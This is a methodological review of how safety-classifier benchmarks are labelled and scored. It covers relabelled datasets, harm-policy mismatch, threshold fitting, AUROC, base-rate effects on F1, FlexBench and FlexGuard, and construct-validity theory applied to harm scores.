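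This procedure also favors CourtGuard in the new rankings, because every changed label turns one of its errors into a correct answer. The accuracy of one version of CourtGuard rose from 0.75 to 0.89 on BeaverTails and from 0.72 to 0.86 on ToxicChat. Both gains nearly equal the share of labels the reviewers changed. The relabelled benchmarks therefore do not fairly compare CourtGuard with its competitors.

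The new labels are more useful for comparing two other classifiers. On ToxicChat's original labels, Llama Guard 4 had an accuracy of 0.69 and JailJudge-Finetuned, a model trained to recognize successful jailbreaks, had 0.64. On the new labels they had 0.77 and 0.79, so their order reversed. The gap changed by 7 points, well within the 2*d* limit of 29. This comparison may still favor whichever classifier agrees more often with CourtGuard.

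Suleymanov and colleagues sometimes describe the original labels as noisy, but acknowledge that a changed label often reflects a different policy rather than an error in the benchmark. ToxicChat's labels cover toxic messages and jailbreak attempts by users, whereas the reviewers judged the chatbot's reply. If the chatbot refused or returned nothing, they labeled the item safe. BeaverTails has broad categories, such as controversial political topics, that MLCommons's policy lacks.

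Some changes look like plain corrections. The BeaverTails annotators had labelled a botanical description of foxglove unsafe, apparently because it mentioned that the plant is toxic. Others are debatable. HarmBench, a collection of harmful requests, includes one for help finding garages in Los Angeles that dismantle stolen cars. The chatbot suggested contacting the police and checking with junkyards and towing companies. The reviewers changed the reply's label from safe to unsafe because they thought it enabled theft, but another panel could easily have decided that referring someone to the police was harmless.

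### Labels from another classifier

GuardBench, a large comparison of safety classifiers, keeps the original labels of its 40 datasets. Those labels follow different harm policies, so the highest score a classifier can get by applying its own policy perfectly varies by dataset. A classifier that applies its policy almost perfectly can still rank below one that makes more mistakes but has a policy closer to those behind the labels.

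Harsh, Sarmah and Pasquali (2026) compared 14 classifiers on 79,331 items in *Benchmarking Open-Source Safety Guard Models*. About 85 percent of the items, including every safe one, came from RealToxicityPrompts, a collection of text from the web. They labelled a text from this collection unsafe if the highest of its seven scores from Google's Perspective API exceeded 0.5. Most of the benchmark therefore measures how well each classifier agrees with Perspective, which is itself a classifier. The remaining items, all labelled unsafe, came from BeaverTails and two collections of harmful requests.

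The researchers also tried other cutoffs for the labels, from 0.3 to 0.7. This comes close to a real change of policy, because the texts and the classifiers' decisions stay the same while the definition of "unsafe" becomes more lenient. The table shows the F1 scores of the five classifiers with the highest recall. For comparison, the last row gives the score a classifier would get by flagging everything.

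| Classifier | Cutoff 0.3 | Cutoff 0.5 | Cutoff 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard (4 billion parameters) | 0.819 | 0.756 | 0.494 |
| Nemotron Safety Guard | 0.756 | 0.761 | 0.525 |
| WildGuard | 0.739 | 0.734 | 0.531 |
| MD-Judge | 0.715 | 0.720 | 0.543 |
| Granite Guardian | 0.692 | 0.726 | 0.553 |
| Flags everything | 0.951 | 0.707 | 0.392 |

The ranking of the five classifiers reverses completely between the lowest cutoff and the highest. This is partly because the base rate of unsafe items falls from 91 to 24 percent as the cutoff rises, so classifiers that flag many items lose their advantage. This change in the base rate is part of how strictness affects rankings, because a stricter policy labels more items unsafe by definition.

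Harsh and colleagues describe the rankings as stable because they rank by recall, and Qwen3Guard has the highest recall at every cutoff. They chose recall because they consider missed harm worse than a false alarm. However, recall does not penalize false alarms, so a classifier that flagged everything would have ranked first with 100 percent recall. At the default cutoff of 0.5, Nemotron Safety Guard has higher F1 and accuracy than Qwen3Guard.

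Qwen3Guard's first place also depends on the researchers' decision to count its "controversial" label as unsafe. They report that counting the label as safe would lower the classifier's recall from 84 to 47 percent and move it to tenth place. Its precision would rise from 69 to 89 percent, the highest in the study.

The researchers call classifiers with low recall dangerously conservative. Llama Guard 4 caught 81 percent of the unsafe items about violence but only 19 percent of the harassment and 12 percent of the profanity. One explanation is that Meta's policy has no category for profanity or ordinary insults, so Llama Guard 4 isn't meant to flag most of these texts. This is simpler than the researchers' suggestion that it relies on keywords and misses implicit harm, and a classifier that relied on keywords should find swearing easy to catch.

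A policy mismatch does not explain every low score. MetaHateBERT, which detects only hate speech, came last with a recall of 16 percent. Its narrow policy would explain why it missed items about violence or self-harm, but not why it caught only 20 percent of the items in the hate category. Either it performs badly at its own task or its definition of hate differs sharply from Perspective's.

### Labels from written rules

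Kang, Chen and colleagues (2025) based the labels in *POLY-GUARD* on published policies. They collected more than 150 policy documents from eight areas, including finance, law, education and social media, and extracted over 1,000 rules. For each rule, language models wrote examples that broke it, then safe examples on the same topic that followed it. The dataset has more than 100,000 items, about half of them unsafe, and is unrelated to the classifier PolyGuard-Qwen-7B.

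Each label is therefore based on a written rule, unlike the labels in most benchmarks. The labels' reliability depends on the models that wrote the examples, since a text meant to break a rule may not break it. Kang and colleagues tested 19 classifiers and reported F1, recall and the share of safe items that each wrongly flagged.

Many of the lowest scores occur where a classifier's policy barely overlaps with the rules. The two ShieldGemma models had F1 scores between 0 and 0.03 on items about finance and law. None of ShieldGemma's four categories clearly covers insider trading or forged court filings. The larger model reached 0.51 on cybersecurity, which is closer to ShieldGemma's "Dangerous Content" category.

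Kang and colleagues describe such results as gaps in coverage. This is fair for a bank choosing a classifier, because the bank needs to know that ShieldGemma will not catch financial fraud, whatever the reason. But a score near zero does not measure how well ShieldGemma applies its own four categories.

The researchers also conclude that classifiers have a conservative bias, meaning that they err toward missing harm rather than raising false alarms. On social media items, for instance, average precision was 0.70 and average recall was 0.48. Classifiers with narrower policies than the benchmark's would produce the same pattern even without this bias. To tell the two explanations apart, the researchers would need to label some of the items under each classifier's own policy.

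Improvement between versions is equally hard to interpret. Llama Guard's average F1 on items based on Instagram's rules rose from 0.29 in the first version to 0.61 in the fourth. Its F1 for misinformation rose from 0.05 to 0.69, while F1 for hate speech fell from 0.78 to 0.73 between the third version and the fourth. Meta changed Llama Guard's categories over this period, so some of the improvement may come from a policy that overlaps more with Instagram's.

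F1 can also make a classifier that guesses look competitive. Kang and colleagues report that the 1-billion-parameter version of Llama Guard 3 had an average F1 of 0.485, against 0.423 for the 8-billion-parameter version, and take this as evidence that larger models are not always better. But the small model's precision and recall were both close to 50 percent in every area, which is what a coin toss would achieve on a balanced dataset. Flagging everything would have given an F1 of 0.67, higher than Llama Guard 4 achieved in any area except cybersecurity.

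### Stable rankings in Safety-Flag

Some evidence suggests that rankings are more robust. *Safety-Flag* (Hu, 2026) combined about 200 items from each of seven benchmarks, with roughly equal numbers of safe and unsafe items. It ranked five general-purpose language models by macro-F1, the average of the F1 for unsafe items and the F1 for safe ones. The order of the models stayed the same when any one benchmark was removed, and in every random subsample of 100 items per benchmark.

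These tests rule out the possibility that one unusual benchmark or small samples produced the ranking. Both tests keep the original labels of each benchmark in Safety-Flag, so when Hu removes one benchmark, the other six still apply the same policies to the same items. If the benchmarks all have a lenient policy on insults, the ranking will favor models that let insults pass, whichever benchmark Hu leaves out. A change of policy could affect all seven benchmarks at once and in the same direction.

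The models' ranking changes from one benchmark to another. OLMo-2-7B, which flags little, ties for the best average of false-alarm and miss rates among the five models on WildGuard's items. It has the worst on BeaverTails, where it misses 94 percent of the unsafe items. A user whose policy resembled BeaverTails' would learn little from OLMo-2-7B's average across benchmarks.

The five models also differ more than most safety classifiers do. Their macro-F1 scores run from 0.44 to 0.82, and they make opposite kinds of errors. Llama-3.1-8B flags 85 percent of safe items, while OLMo-2-7B misses 54 percent of unsafe ones. All five received the same general instruction to flag unsafe content, whereas developers train safety classifiers on different policies. Hu also tested four safety classifiers, but checked only that they still have fewer false alarms and more accurate confidence than the general-purpose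 models on average, not whether the four keep their order.

Hu does account for policy differences elsewhere. The study reports results for each benchmark and does not treat the combined labels as a universal policy. The comparison with safety classifiers excludes a benchmark of everyday moral judgments because the classifiers' policies do not cover them. Hu also attributes many of ShieldGemma's misses on BeaverTails to ShieldGemma's policy, which has only four categories.

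A check of the labels points to one mismatch within Safety-Flag. Hu had two language models, one from OpenAI and one from Anthropic, relabel 25 items from each of six benchmarks under a common instruction. Their labels agreed closely with the original labels overall (kappa 0.89 and 0.87) but less so on Aegis (0.68 and 0.61), although the two models agreed with each other there at 0.91. Both models seem to have applied the common instruction in the same way, and that instruction seems to differ from Aegis's policy. With only 25 items, each model disagreed with Aegis's original labels on just four or five. But Aegis is also the English benchmark on which Qwen3Guard's two modes differ most.

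The 2*d* limit gives a rough idea of how much a policy change could matter for Safety-Flag. Gemma-2-9B leads Qwen2.5-7B by 3.2 points of accuracy, so relabeling 23 of the roughly 1,400 items could reverse their order. Llama-3.1-8B is 29 points behind Gemma-2-9B and could not catch up unless more than 200 labels changed.

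## Whether adjusting the threshold makes classifiers comparable

Some policies differ only in strictness. Two platforms may agree that a threat is worse than an insult and an insult worse than gentle teasing, but disagree about where to start blocking. A tester could then compare how well classifiers rank items by severity, and let each platform set the threshold that suits its policy. Wang and Li (2025), in *OpenGuardrails*, propose a version of this as a practical way to handle conflicting policies. Their classifier lets an operator set a sensitivity threshold for each request and switch categories on or off. They prefer this to Qwen3Guard's strict and loose modes, which give the operator only two settings.

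### How a threshold can stand in for a policy

Suppose two classifiers, K and L, score four requests to a chatbot:

| Request | Severity | K's score | L's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A birthday greeting for a colleague | None | 0.01 | 0.05 |
| A joke about his bald patch | Mild | 0.04 | 0.60 |
| A message calling him an idiot | Moderate | 0.10 | 0.40 |
| An anonymous threat to break his arm | Severe | 0.30 | 0.90 |

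K ranks all four requests correctly, so a threshold of 0.07 gives it a perfect F1 under a policy against moderate and severe harassment. At the usual threshold of 0.5, K flags nothing and its F1 is 0, while L flags the joke and the threat and gets 0.50. For K, a threshold of 0.02 would suit a stricter platform that also bans the joke, and 0.20 would suit one that bans only threats. L ranks the joke above the insult, so no threshold makes it fit the original policy. Its best F1 under that policy is 0.80, from flagging everything except the greeting.

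In classifiers built on language models, the unsafe probability comes from two logits *z*, the numbers that the model assigns to "safe" and "unsafe" as its next word:

p(unsafe) = exp(*z* for "unsafe") / [exp(*z* for "unsafe") + exp(*z* for "safe")]

With logits of 1 for "unsafe" and 2 for "safe", the probability of "unsafe" is 0.27. The classifier would answer "safe", but with a threshold of 0.2 it would flag the content. Wang and Li argue that Qwen3Guard cannot be adjusted this way because its output starts with a fixed heading instead of a verdict. Other researchers have adjusted it by reading the probabilities at the point in the output where the verdict appears.

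To fit a threshold, a tester takes labelled items that are not in the test set, tries many thresholds, and keeps the one with the highest F1. *Beyond Red-Teaming* (2026) uses two other rules. One maximizes the sum of recall and the share of safe items that pass. The other sets the threshold at the lowest score of any known harmful item, so that none of those items gets through. A single harmful item with an unusually low score can then cause many false alarms.

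The default threshold can be far from the best one. *SEA-SafeguardBench* (Tasawong, Ngui and colleagues, 2025) tested classifiers on Southeast Asian languages and found that the F1 of ShieldGemma and Llama Guard 3 peaked at a threshold of about 0.1, so a comparison at 0.5 would have understated how well both can perform.

### The area under the ROC curve

The ROC curve plots a classifier's recall against its false positive rate, the share of safe items it wrongly flags, at every threshold. The area under the curve, called the ROC AUC or AUROC, is the chance that a random unsafe item scores higher than a random safe one. Under the middle policy in the example, two requests are unsafe and two are safe, which makes four pairs of one unsafe and one safe request. K orders all four pairs correctly, so its AUROC is 1.00, while L orders three correctly, for 0.75.

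AUROC does not depend on the threshold or the base rate. Including ten copies of every safe item would lower F1 but leave AUROC unchanged. However, AUROC does depend on the policy, which determines which items count as unsafe. L's AUROC is 0.75 under the middle policy but 1.00 under the stricter and the more lenient one, so a tester should calculate it separately for each level of strictness.

A service that returns only a verdict gives a single point on its ROC curve. If its recall is 0.70 at a false positive rate of 0.05, nobody outside the company can tell what its recall would be at a false positive rate of 0.10. Inan and colleagues could not calculate the area under the precision-recall curve for GPT-4 or for Microsoft's Azure service, which returned a whole number from 0 to 6 per category. Hu left the score-based results for OpenAI's gpt-5.4-mini blank because its interface does not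 return the probabilities. Tasawong and colleagues converted grades such as "low", "medium" and "high" into numbers, but this gives only a few usable thresholds and many ties. AUROC also requires both safe and unsafe items, so it cannot be calculated on benchmarks that contain only harmful requests.

Even when a classifier returns probabilities, adjusting its threshold may change few decisions. In *When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?*, Na (2026) examined a classifier that writes out its reasoning before giving a verdict and found that 99.8 percent of its scores were practically 0 or 1. When Na limited false positives to 1 percent, the classifier kept only about a tenth of its recall. Na tested only one classifier of this kind and was promoting a rival that doesn't write out its reasoning, so the problem may not be general. But Tasawong and colleagues found a similar pattern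 in three models without written reasoning. They expected middling scores for "sensitive" items, on which annotators had reached no clear majority, but most scores were near the extremes. Moving a threshold within the middle of the scale would change few of the decisions on those items.

A classifier can also rank items well but give poorly calibrated probabilities. *Safety Reconstructed* (2026) reports that Qwen3Guard separates safe from unsafe items well but often assigns high confidence to its wrong answers. Hu corrected overconfidence in six general-purpose models by dividing each model's logits by a constant. This made the probabilities between 2.8 and 6 times more accurate by a standard measure, but it could not change the order of the items or the decisions at a threshold of 0.5.

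### FlexBench

*FlexGuard* (Ding, Li and colleagues, 2026) tests what happens when only strictness changes. Its benchmark, FlexBench, contains 2,000 prompts and 2,000 prompt-reply pairs from existing benchmarks. Human annotators checked a language model's suggested labels and sorted the items into five severity tiers: benign, low, moderate, high and extreme. FlexBench then applies three regimes to these tiers. The strict regime allows only benign items, the moderate regime also allows low-severity ones, and the loose regime prohibits only high and extreme ones.

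The researchers fitted a new threshold for each classifier in each regime, using separate validation items. The table gives F1 scores on prompts, multiplied by 100. The last row gives the score for flagging every prompt.

| Classifier | Strict | Moderate | Loose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard (8 billion parameters) | 83.0 | 75.2 | 67.1 |
| BingoGuard | 81.8 | 72.5 | 68.3 |
| WildGuard | 78.8 | 74.4 | 59.2 |
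| Llama Guard 3 | 66.7 | 54.0 | 56.6 |
| FlexGuard | 84.0 | 83.1 | 78.3 |
| Flags everything | 66.7 | 54.5 | 40.0 |

Ding and colleagues conclude that adjusting the threshold does not make ordinary classifiers stable when strictness changes. Their main example is Qwen3Guard, whose F1 fell by 19.2 percent, or 16 points, between the strict and loose regimes.

The new thresholds did help, though. In the loose regime, Qwen3Guard's strict mode scored 54.8 with its default decisions and 67.1 with a fitted threshold, about the same as its loose mode (66.7).

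Fitting a threshold by F1 can also produce a useless one. Llama Guard 3's F1 in the strict regime rose from 48.3 with its default decisions to 66.7 with a fitted threshold, but 66.7 is exactly the score for flagging every prompt, so the threshold was probably low enough to do that. On replies in the moderate regime, WildGuard's F1 fell from 77.5 with its default decisions to 54.5 with a fitted threshold, which is the score for flagging every reply. A fitted threshold should not do so much worse than the default, so the fitting probably failed.

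### How the base rate lowers F1

The regimes in FlexBench also differ in their base rates of unsafe items, and a lower base rate by itself lowers F1. Half of the items are benign and the other four tiers are equal in size, so 50 percent of items are unsafe in the strict regime, 37.5 percent in the moderate one and 25 percent in the loose one.

A classifier can have a recall of 0.90 and a false positive rate of 0.10 in both the strict and the loose regime and still get different F1 scores. On 2,000 prompts in the strict regime, it makes 900 correct flags and 100 false ones, for an F1 of 0.90. On 2,000 prompts in the loose regime, it makes 450 correct flags and 150 false ones, so its precision drops to 0.75 and its F1 to 0.82, with no change in skill.

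The effect is larger for a classifier that raises more false alarms. With a recall of 0.90 and a false positive rate of 0.26 in both regimes, F1 would fall from 0.83 to 0.67, the same drop as Qwen3Guard's. Ding and colleagues report neither these rates nor AUROC, so their results do not show how much of the drop comes from the base rate. Some of it may well come from weaker ranking, because the loose regime moves insults and other milder violations into the safe class, and these are harder than recipes to tell apart from severe violations. AUROC for each regime would show how much weaker the ranking is.

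*On Model Evaluation under Non-constant Class Imbalance* (2020) points out that the base rate can reverse a ranking. Suppose classifier M has a recall of 0.95 and a false positive rate of 0.20, while N has 0.80 and 0.05. When half of the items are unsafe, M has the higher F1 score, 0.88 to 0.86. When a quarter are unsafe, N has the higher score, 0.82 to 0.75. *Balanced Accuracy* (2025) recommends averaging recall and the share of safe items that pass. This average does not change with the base rate, and it is 0.875 for both M and N.

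To break such a tie, a user has to decide how much worse a missed harm is than a false alarm. Hu's formula for the expected cost per item includes both that weight and the base rate:

cost = (1 − base rate) × false positive rate + base rate × weight × miss rate

In Hu's tests, OLMo-2-7B wrongly flagged 10 percent of safe items and missed 54 percent of unsafe ones, while Gemma-2-9B wrongly flagged 27 percent and missed 7.5 percent. If 5 percent of a platform's items are harmful and both errors count equally, the average error per item is 0.12 for OLMo and 0.26 for Gemma. If a miss counts ten times as much as a false flag, the weighted average is 0.36 for OLMo and 0.30 for Gemma.

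### FlexGuard's continuous score

Ding and colleagues also trained a classifier, FlexGuard, to score severity directly. It names a risk category and gives a score from 0 to 100, with 20 points for each severity tier. To create training data, a language model scored items from two existing datasets according to a written rubric. The researchers then rescaled the scores to agree with each dataset's labels, so that safe items fell between 0 and 40 and unsafe items between 40 and 100. For example, a raw score of 50 became 20 if the item was labelled safe and 70 if it was labelled unsafe. They trained a general-purpose model to imitate these scores, then used reinforcement learning to reward correct categories and scores close to the target. An operator can use the rubric's thresholds of 20, 40 and 60 or fit new ones.

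With fitted thresholds, FlexGuard's average F1 across the three regimes was 81.8 on prompts and 80.3 on replies, the highest in the study. A version trained only on safe and unsafe labels averaged 64.3 on prompts, which suggests that graded training data matters a lot. FlexGuard's F1 on prompts fell by only 6 points from the strict regime to the loose one, despite the lower base rate.

But FlexGuard was trained with the same severity rubric used to label FlexBench, while its competitors were trained on other policies. On five public prompt benchmarks with their original labels, FlexGuard lost its advantage, averaging 84.0, the same as Qwen3Guard's loose mode and slightly below BingoGuard's 84.4. On replies, it kept a small lead over Qwen3Guard's loose mode, 88.3 to 87.6.

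The comparison with GPT-5, which received written instructions for each regime, is weaker still. For prompts, the strict and moderate instructions contained the same decision rule, yet GPT-5's F1 rose from 71.0 to 77.6 between those regimes. The change therefore came almost entirely from the labels and is little evidence of whether GPT-5 can adapt to a stricter policy.

### Ranking and labelling as separate abilities

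In *What Does a Safety Label Measure?*, Barrios and Barrios (2026) measured ranking and labelling separately. They tested 14 small general-purpose models that read images, not specialised safety classifiers. One benchmark, MSSBench chat, has 600 pairs of photographs, with the same request for both photographs in a pair. In one pair, a user asks for camera settings to photograph moving trains, either from above a rail yard or while standing on the track. Qwen3.5-2B gave the rail yard an unsafe probability of 8.5 percent and the track 26.9 percent. It ranked the two scenes correctly but labelled both safe, because both scores were below 50 percent.

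Over all pairs, this model ranked the unsafe scene higher 88.0 percent of the time but labelled both scenes correctly only 40.0 percent of the time. Part of that gap is to be expected, because labelling a pair requires two correct answers. Random scores would rank 50 percent of pairs correctly and label both scenes correctly in 25 percent, given a threshold at the median score. Barrios and Barrios therefore compare the ranking rate with the model's accuracy on single scenes, 69.8 percent. They divide the remaining gap of 18 points into three parts:

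- About 9 points come from the threshold. The best single threshold would raise accuracy to 79.0 percent.
- About 7 points come from overlap, because some safe scenes score higher than unsafe scenes from other pairs.
- About 2 points come from ranking that works only within pairs. This part is small enough to be due to chance.

A model can therefore rank two scenes correctly by danger and still have its threshold in the wrong place. Counting only its verdicts in a benchmark would underrate the model, though counting only its rankings would overstate how well it protects users at its default threshold. Changing the threshold would help, but less than the 88.0 percent suggests. When Barrios and Barrios chose the threshold on one half of the data and tested it on the other, it closed between 32 and 45 percent of the gap for the two models that ranked scenes best.

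The benchmark has a flaw that could have inflated the ranking results. Its unsafe photographs tend to be larger, and a rule based only on image size labels 82.3 percent of scenes correctly. However, giving all the images the same dimensions barely changed the AUROC of the two best rankers, so they were not relying on size.

Fitted thresholds may also fail when conditions change. The part of Qwen3.5-2B's gap due to its threshold ranged from 1.5 to 10.3 points depending on how the instructions were worded. In a related test, *UniGuard* set a confidence cutoff so that its classifier would decide at least 80 percent of cases itself and refer the rest to a person or a stronger model. On three unfamiliar benchmarks, a version without special confidence training decided only 34 to 42 percent of cases, while a version with it decided 73 to 78 percent. A platform that fits a threshold on one kind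 of traffic should check it again before using it on another.

### Policies that do not fit on one scale

Adjusting the threshold cannot make a classifier built for one policy correctly apply another if each policy prohibits something the other allows. Suppose one policy prohibits depicting violence and the other prohibits encouraging it. A bayonet charge in a war novel violates only the first policy, while a post urging fans to beat up a referee, with no description of the beating, violates only the second. A classifier that applies the first policy correctly must score the novel passage higher than the post. Any threshold low enough to flag the post would therefore also flag the passage, which the second policy allows.

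Raising a threshold only removes flags, so one score can match two policies perfectly only if the stricter policy prohibits everything the more lenient one does. Otherwise, each policy prohibits some items that the other allows, and the smallest possible number of errors across both policies is the size of the smaller group. In the earlier example with 1,000 items, policy A alone prohibited 120 and policy B alone prohibited 20, so one score with two thresholds must make at least 20 errors. If each policy alone prohibited 70 items, the policies would still disagree on 140 items, but the minimum would rise to 70 errors.

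Separate scores for each category solve part of the problem. A platform could set a low threshold for insults and a high one for violence, or switch a category off, as Wang and Li propose. But the same conflict can arise within a category. Ding and colleagues introduce their work with the examples of X, which allows consensual adult content if users label it, and Reddit communities that restrict sexual content. Yet their rubric for prompts puts requests for pornography in the same top tier as requests for sexual content involving minors. A platform that allows only requests for pornography cannot separate the two by choosing a tier, and even the loose regime prohibits both.

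Adjusting the threshold also cannot make a classifier detect a category of harm it never learned to detect. In 2023, OpenAI's moderation service had no category for weapons. Inan and colleagues tested it on prompts about guns and illegal weapons and measured an area under the precision-recall curve of 0.035, compared with about 0.02 for random scores. That measure covers every threshold, so none would have made the service useful for finding those prompts.

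## Whether a safety score measures one thing

Adjusting thresholds can reconcile two policies only if harmfulness lies on a single scale that the policies divide at different points. A classifier's score is meant to show how harmful a text is, and a benchmark score, such as F1, is meant to show how well a classifier detects harm. Testers can't observe harmfulness or detection skill directly, so they infer both from labels and decisions.

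### Construct validity

Psychologists have the same difficulty with anxiety and intelligence. They call such an attribute a construct, and construct validity is how well a score measures the construct it is meant to measure. In *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests*, Cronbach and Meehl (1955) wrote that testers must investigate construct validity whenever no available standard fully defines the quality of interest. F1 needs this investigation when someone uses it to measure how well a classifier detects harm, but not when they use it only to measure agreement with one benchmark's labels.

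Cronbach and Meehl imagined a test that predicts how much students' palms will sweat when they are told they have failed an exam. The test needs no interpretation if it is used only to make that prediction. But if a psychologist says that it measures proneness to anxiety, a critic can reply that it measures academic ambition. The psychologist then needs other evidence, such as a match between the scores and acquaintances' ratings of how tense the students are.

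Messick, in *Validity of Psychological Assessment* (1995), argued that validity is a property of a score's meaning, not of the test. A benchmark labelled under Meta's policy could be a valid measure of how well classifiers follow that policy but a poor measure of how well they protect children. Messick named two main threats to validity. Construct underrepresentation means that a test leaves out part of what it is meant to measure, like a history exam that covers only battles. Construct-irrelevant variance means that scores vary for unrelated reasons, as when a history exam is so hard to read that it partly tests reading.

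Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden (2004), in *The concept of validity*, proposed a simpler definition, in which a test is valid if the attribute it is meant to measure exists and differences in that attribute cause differences in the scores. By this definition, no test can validly measure harmfulness unless harmfulness is a property that texts have, however well the scores correlate with other things.

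Jacobs and Wallach (2019), in *Measurement and Fairness*, applied construct validity to computer systems. One of their examples is COMPAS, an American tool that estimates a defendant's risk of reoffending. It defines reoffending as a new arrest, although some arrests are false and many crimes never lead to one. They also argue that debates over mathematical definitions of fairness are often debates about values. *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (2025) uses their framework to examine language models that judge other models' output, which is close to what safety classifiers do.

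### Evidence about what a safety score measures

Jacobs and Wallach distinguish seven kinds of evidence. The table applies them to the claim that a benchmark score measures skill at detecting harm.

| Kind of evidence | What would support the claim |
|---|---|
| Face | The results look plausible |
| Content | The items cover the relevant harms, and the labels follow a stated idea of harm |
| Convergent | Other sound tests of the same skill give similar results |
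| Discriminant | The scores do not track something else, such as a readiness to flag everything |
| Predictive | Classifiers with high scores let less harm through in use |
| Hypothesis | The scores fit well-founded expectations, for example that training on a rule improves performance on it |
| Consequential | Any bad effects of using the scores do not come from flaws in the test |

F1 can fail on face and discriminant evidence at once. Wang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Safety, or Just Capability?*, audited R-Judge, in which language models judge 571 records of AI agents' actions as safe or unsafe. The records labelled unsafe make up 52.7 percent. A rule that always answers "unsafe" has a recall of 1 and a precision equal to the base rate π, so:

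F1 = 2π / (1 + π) = 0.69

The rule beat five of the 21 models tested, which scored between 0.30 and 0.57 even though all five could partly distinguish safe records from unsafe ones. OpenAI's o3-mini cleared 97 percent of the safe records but missed enough unsafe ones that its F1 was only 0.70. Balanced accuracy, the average of recall and the share of safe records that pass, was 0.76 for o3-mini and 0.50 for the rule. The result also applies to safety classifiers because it follows from the formula for F1.

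In *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?*, Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026) reviewed 210 benchmarks and found that 81 percent test only for risks the builders had defined in advance. Only 38 percent base their definitions or measures on an established framework, a regulation or a social standard. Yu and colleagues coded the benchmarks by hand and treat the exact counts as indicative. Most of these benchmarks test chatbots and other AI systems, but builders of classifier benchmarks reuse many of the same prompts. The review also found that 79 percent of the benchmarks rely on pass-or-fail rates and only 36 of the 210 distinguish levels of severity. This problem applies to classifiers too, because yes-or-no labels lower a classifier's score as much for missing a mild insult as for missing instructions for a bomb.

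Evidence that safety tests measure the same thing is weak when the tests target different behaviour. Wang and colleagues compared 18 models on R-Judge and on two benchmarks that test how models act as agents. Llama-3.1-8B had the best safety score on AgentHarm, which measures how much of a harmful task an agent completes, but on R-Judge it recognized only 4 percent of safe records as safe, the lowest share of any model. AgentHarm also counts a failed attempt at a harmful task as safe, so an incompetent model can get a good safety score. Scores on AgentHarm did correlate with scores on a separate test of whether models comply with harmful requests under jailbreaks, at 0.72 after adjusting for general knowledge.

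Small groups of models can make such comparisons misleading. Wang and colleagues found a correlation of −0.64 between R-Judge and AgentHarm with seven models, which looked like a trade-off, but the correlation was 0.02 with 18 models. A quarter of random groups of seven gave a correlation of at least 0.5, positive or negative. Many comparisons of safety classifiers include 15 or fewer classifiers, so a correlation between two benchmarks' rankings needs the same caution.

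Agreement between classifiers can also be misleading. Jacobs and Wallach point out that COMPAS would probably agree with other tools that treat arrests as crimes. Similarly, two classifiers trained on the same labels may agree because they learned the same mistakes.

It is sometimes unclear whether an outside influence on a safety score is irrelevant to safety. On R-Judge, balanced accuracy correlated at 0.71 with scores on MMLU, a test of general knowledge. That may mean R-Judge partly measures knowledge instead of caution, but a model has to know that two cleaning products react before it can recognize the danger of mixing them. The audit of reclaimed slurs is a clearer example involving a classifier, because WildGuard's flags seemed to depend on whether a post contained a slur, not on whether it attacked anyone.

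To get predictive evidence, a tester needs to know how often each harm occurs in real use. Yu and colleagues multiply the share of harmful requests that a chatbot fails to refuse by how common such requests are. Claude 3 Haiku, an older Anthropic model, refused 95 percent of hateful requests and 81 percent of violent or extremist ones. Using the paper's estimates of prevalence, the model would fail to refuse about 7 hateful requests and about 150 violent or extremist ones per 100,000 messages. (The paper prints a figure equivalent to 1,150 for violence, but its formula gives 150.) A tester could do the same for a classifier by using the share of unsafe items it misses, though the result would count exposures rather than injuries.

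### Harmfulness as one quantity

On one view, every text has some amount of harmfulness, and policies differ only in how much they tolerate. In *Scaling, Equating, and Linking*, a survey of educational measurement, Moses (2025) describes a kind of scale that fits this view, which Louis Guttman proposed in 1944 for measuring attitudes. On such a scale, anyone who agrees with a strong statement should also agree with every milder one. Similarly, any policy that prohibits a text would also prohibit every more harmful text. One test of how well classifiers order texts by harmfulness would then be enough to compare them all, whatever their policies.

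The best argument for this view is that people often agree on which of two texts is more harmful even when they disagree about where to set the threshold. Few people would rank a birthday greeting as more harmful than a death threat. Disagreement about cases in between does not prove that there is nothing to measure. Cronbach and Meehl give the example of temperature, which people first judged by touch. Thermometers roughly agreed with touch but gave more consistent results, and physicists later explained why they worked.

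The main objection is that two real policies can each prohibit something the other allows, as the rules against depicting and encouraging violence do, so no single order of texts fits both. A defender can answer that such cases are rare and that a useful scale can tolerate exceptions. The scale Georg Rasch proposed in 1960 predicts probabilities of answers, so it does not require a perfect order. But the comparison with temperature is still weak. Yu and colleagues note that temperature scales have physical reference points, such as the freezing point of water, and safety scores do not.

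### Harmfulness as several qualities

Another view is that "harmful" covers several separate qualities, such as hatefulness, usefulness to criminals and danger to a vulnerable reader. A classifier could be good at detecting one and bad at detecting another. On this view, testers should report a score for each quality, and anyone who wants a total has to decide how much each one counts.

The best evidence for this view comes from chatbots. *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"* (Stewart, Botter and colleagues, 2026) examined HELM Safety, a Stanford leaderboard. Four of its datasets could plausibly measure one attribute, a model's tendency to refuse harmful requests. Almost every model passed almost every item on three of them, so the researchers analyzed only the fourth, HarmBench, with 81 models and 398 items. Two language models had graded each answer, which passed only if both gave it full marks.

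The researchers first tested whether one ability could explain which models passed which items. They used item response theory, which separates a model's ability from the difficulty of each item:

P(pass) = 1 / (1 + exp(−*a*(θ − *b*)))

Here θ is the model's ability, *b* is the item's difficulty, and *a* is how sharply the item separates strong models from weak ones. In versions with several abilities, each model has several values of θ. The researchers fitted each version to 80 percent of the results and predicted the rest, repeating this with five random splits. They measured the error by log-loss (cross-entropy), where lower is better.

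| Version | Log-loss |
|---|---|
| One ability | 0.470 |
| One ability, with a minimum chance of passing each item | 0.322 |
| Three abilities: direct requests, requests with added context, copyright | 0.258 |
| Seven abilities, one for each of HarmBench's harm categories | 0.255 |

In every split, the version with three abilities predicted the results better than the version with one. The typical probability given to the correct outcome rose from about 72 percent with the best one-ability version to about 77 percent with three abilities.

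Much of the difference seems to come from the copyright items, which ask a model to reproduce protected text. Stewart and colleagues suggest that the result on these items depends mostly on what the model memorized. Without them, two abilities still did better than one, but only slightly, with a log-loss of 0.278 against 0.293. The abilities for direct requests and requests with context were also correlated at 0.79. HarmBench therefore does not measure a single tendency to refuse, but its non-copyright items come fairly close to doing so.

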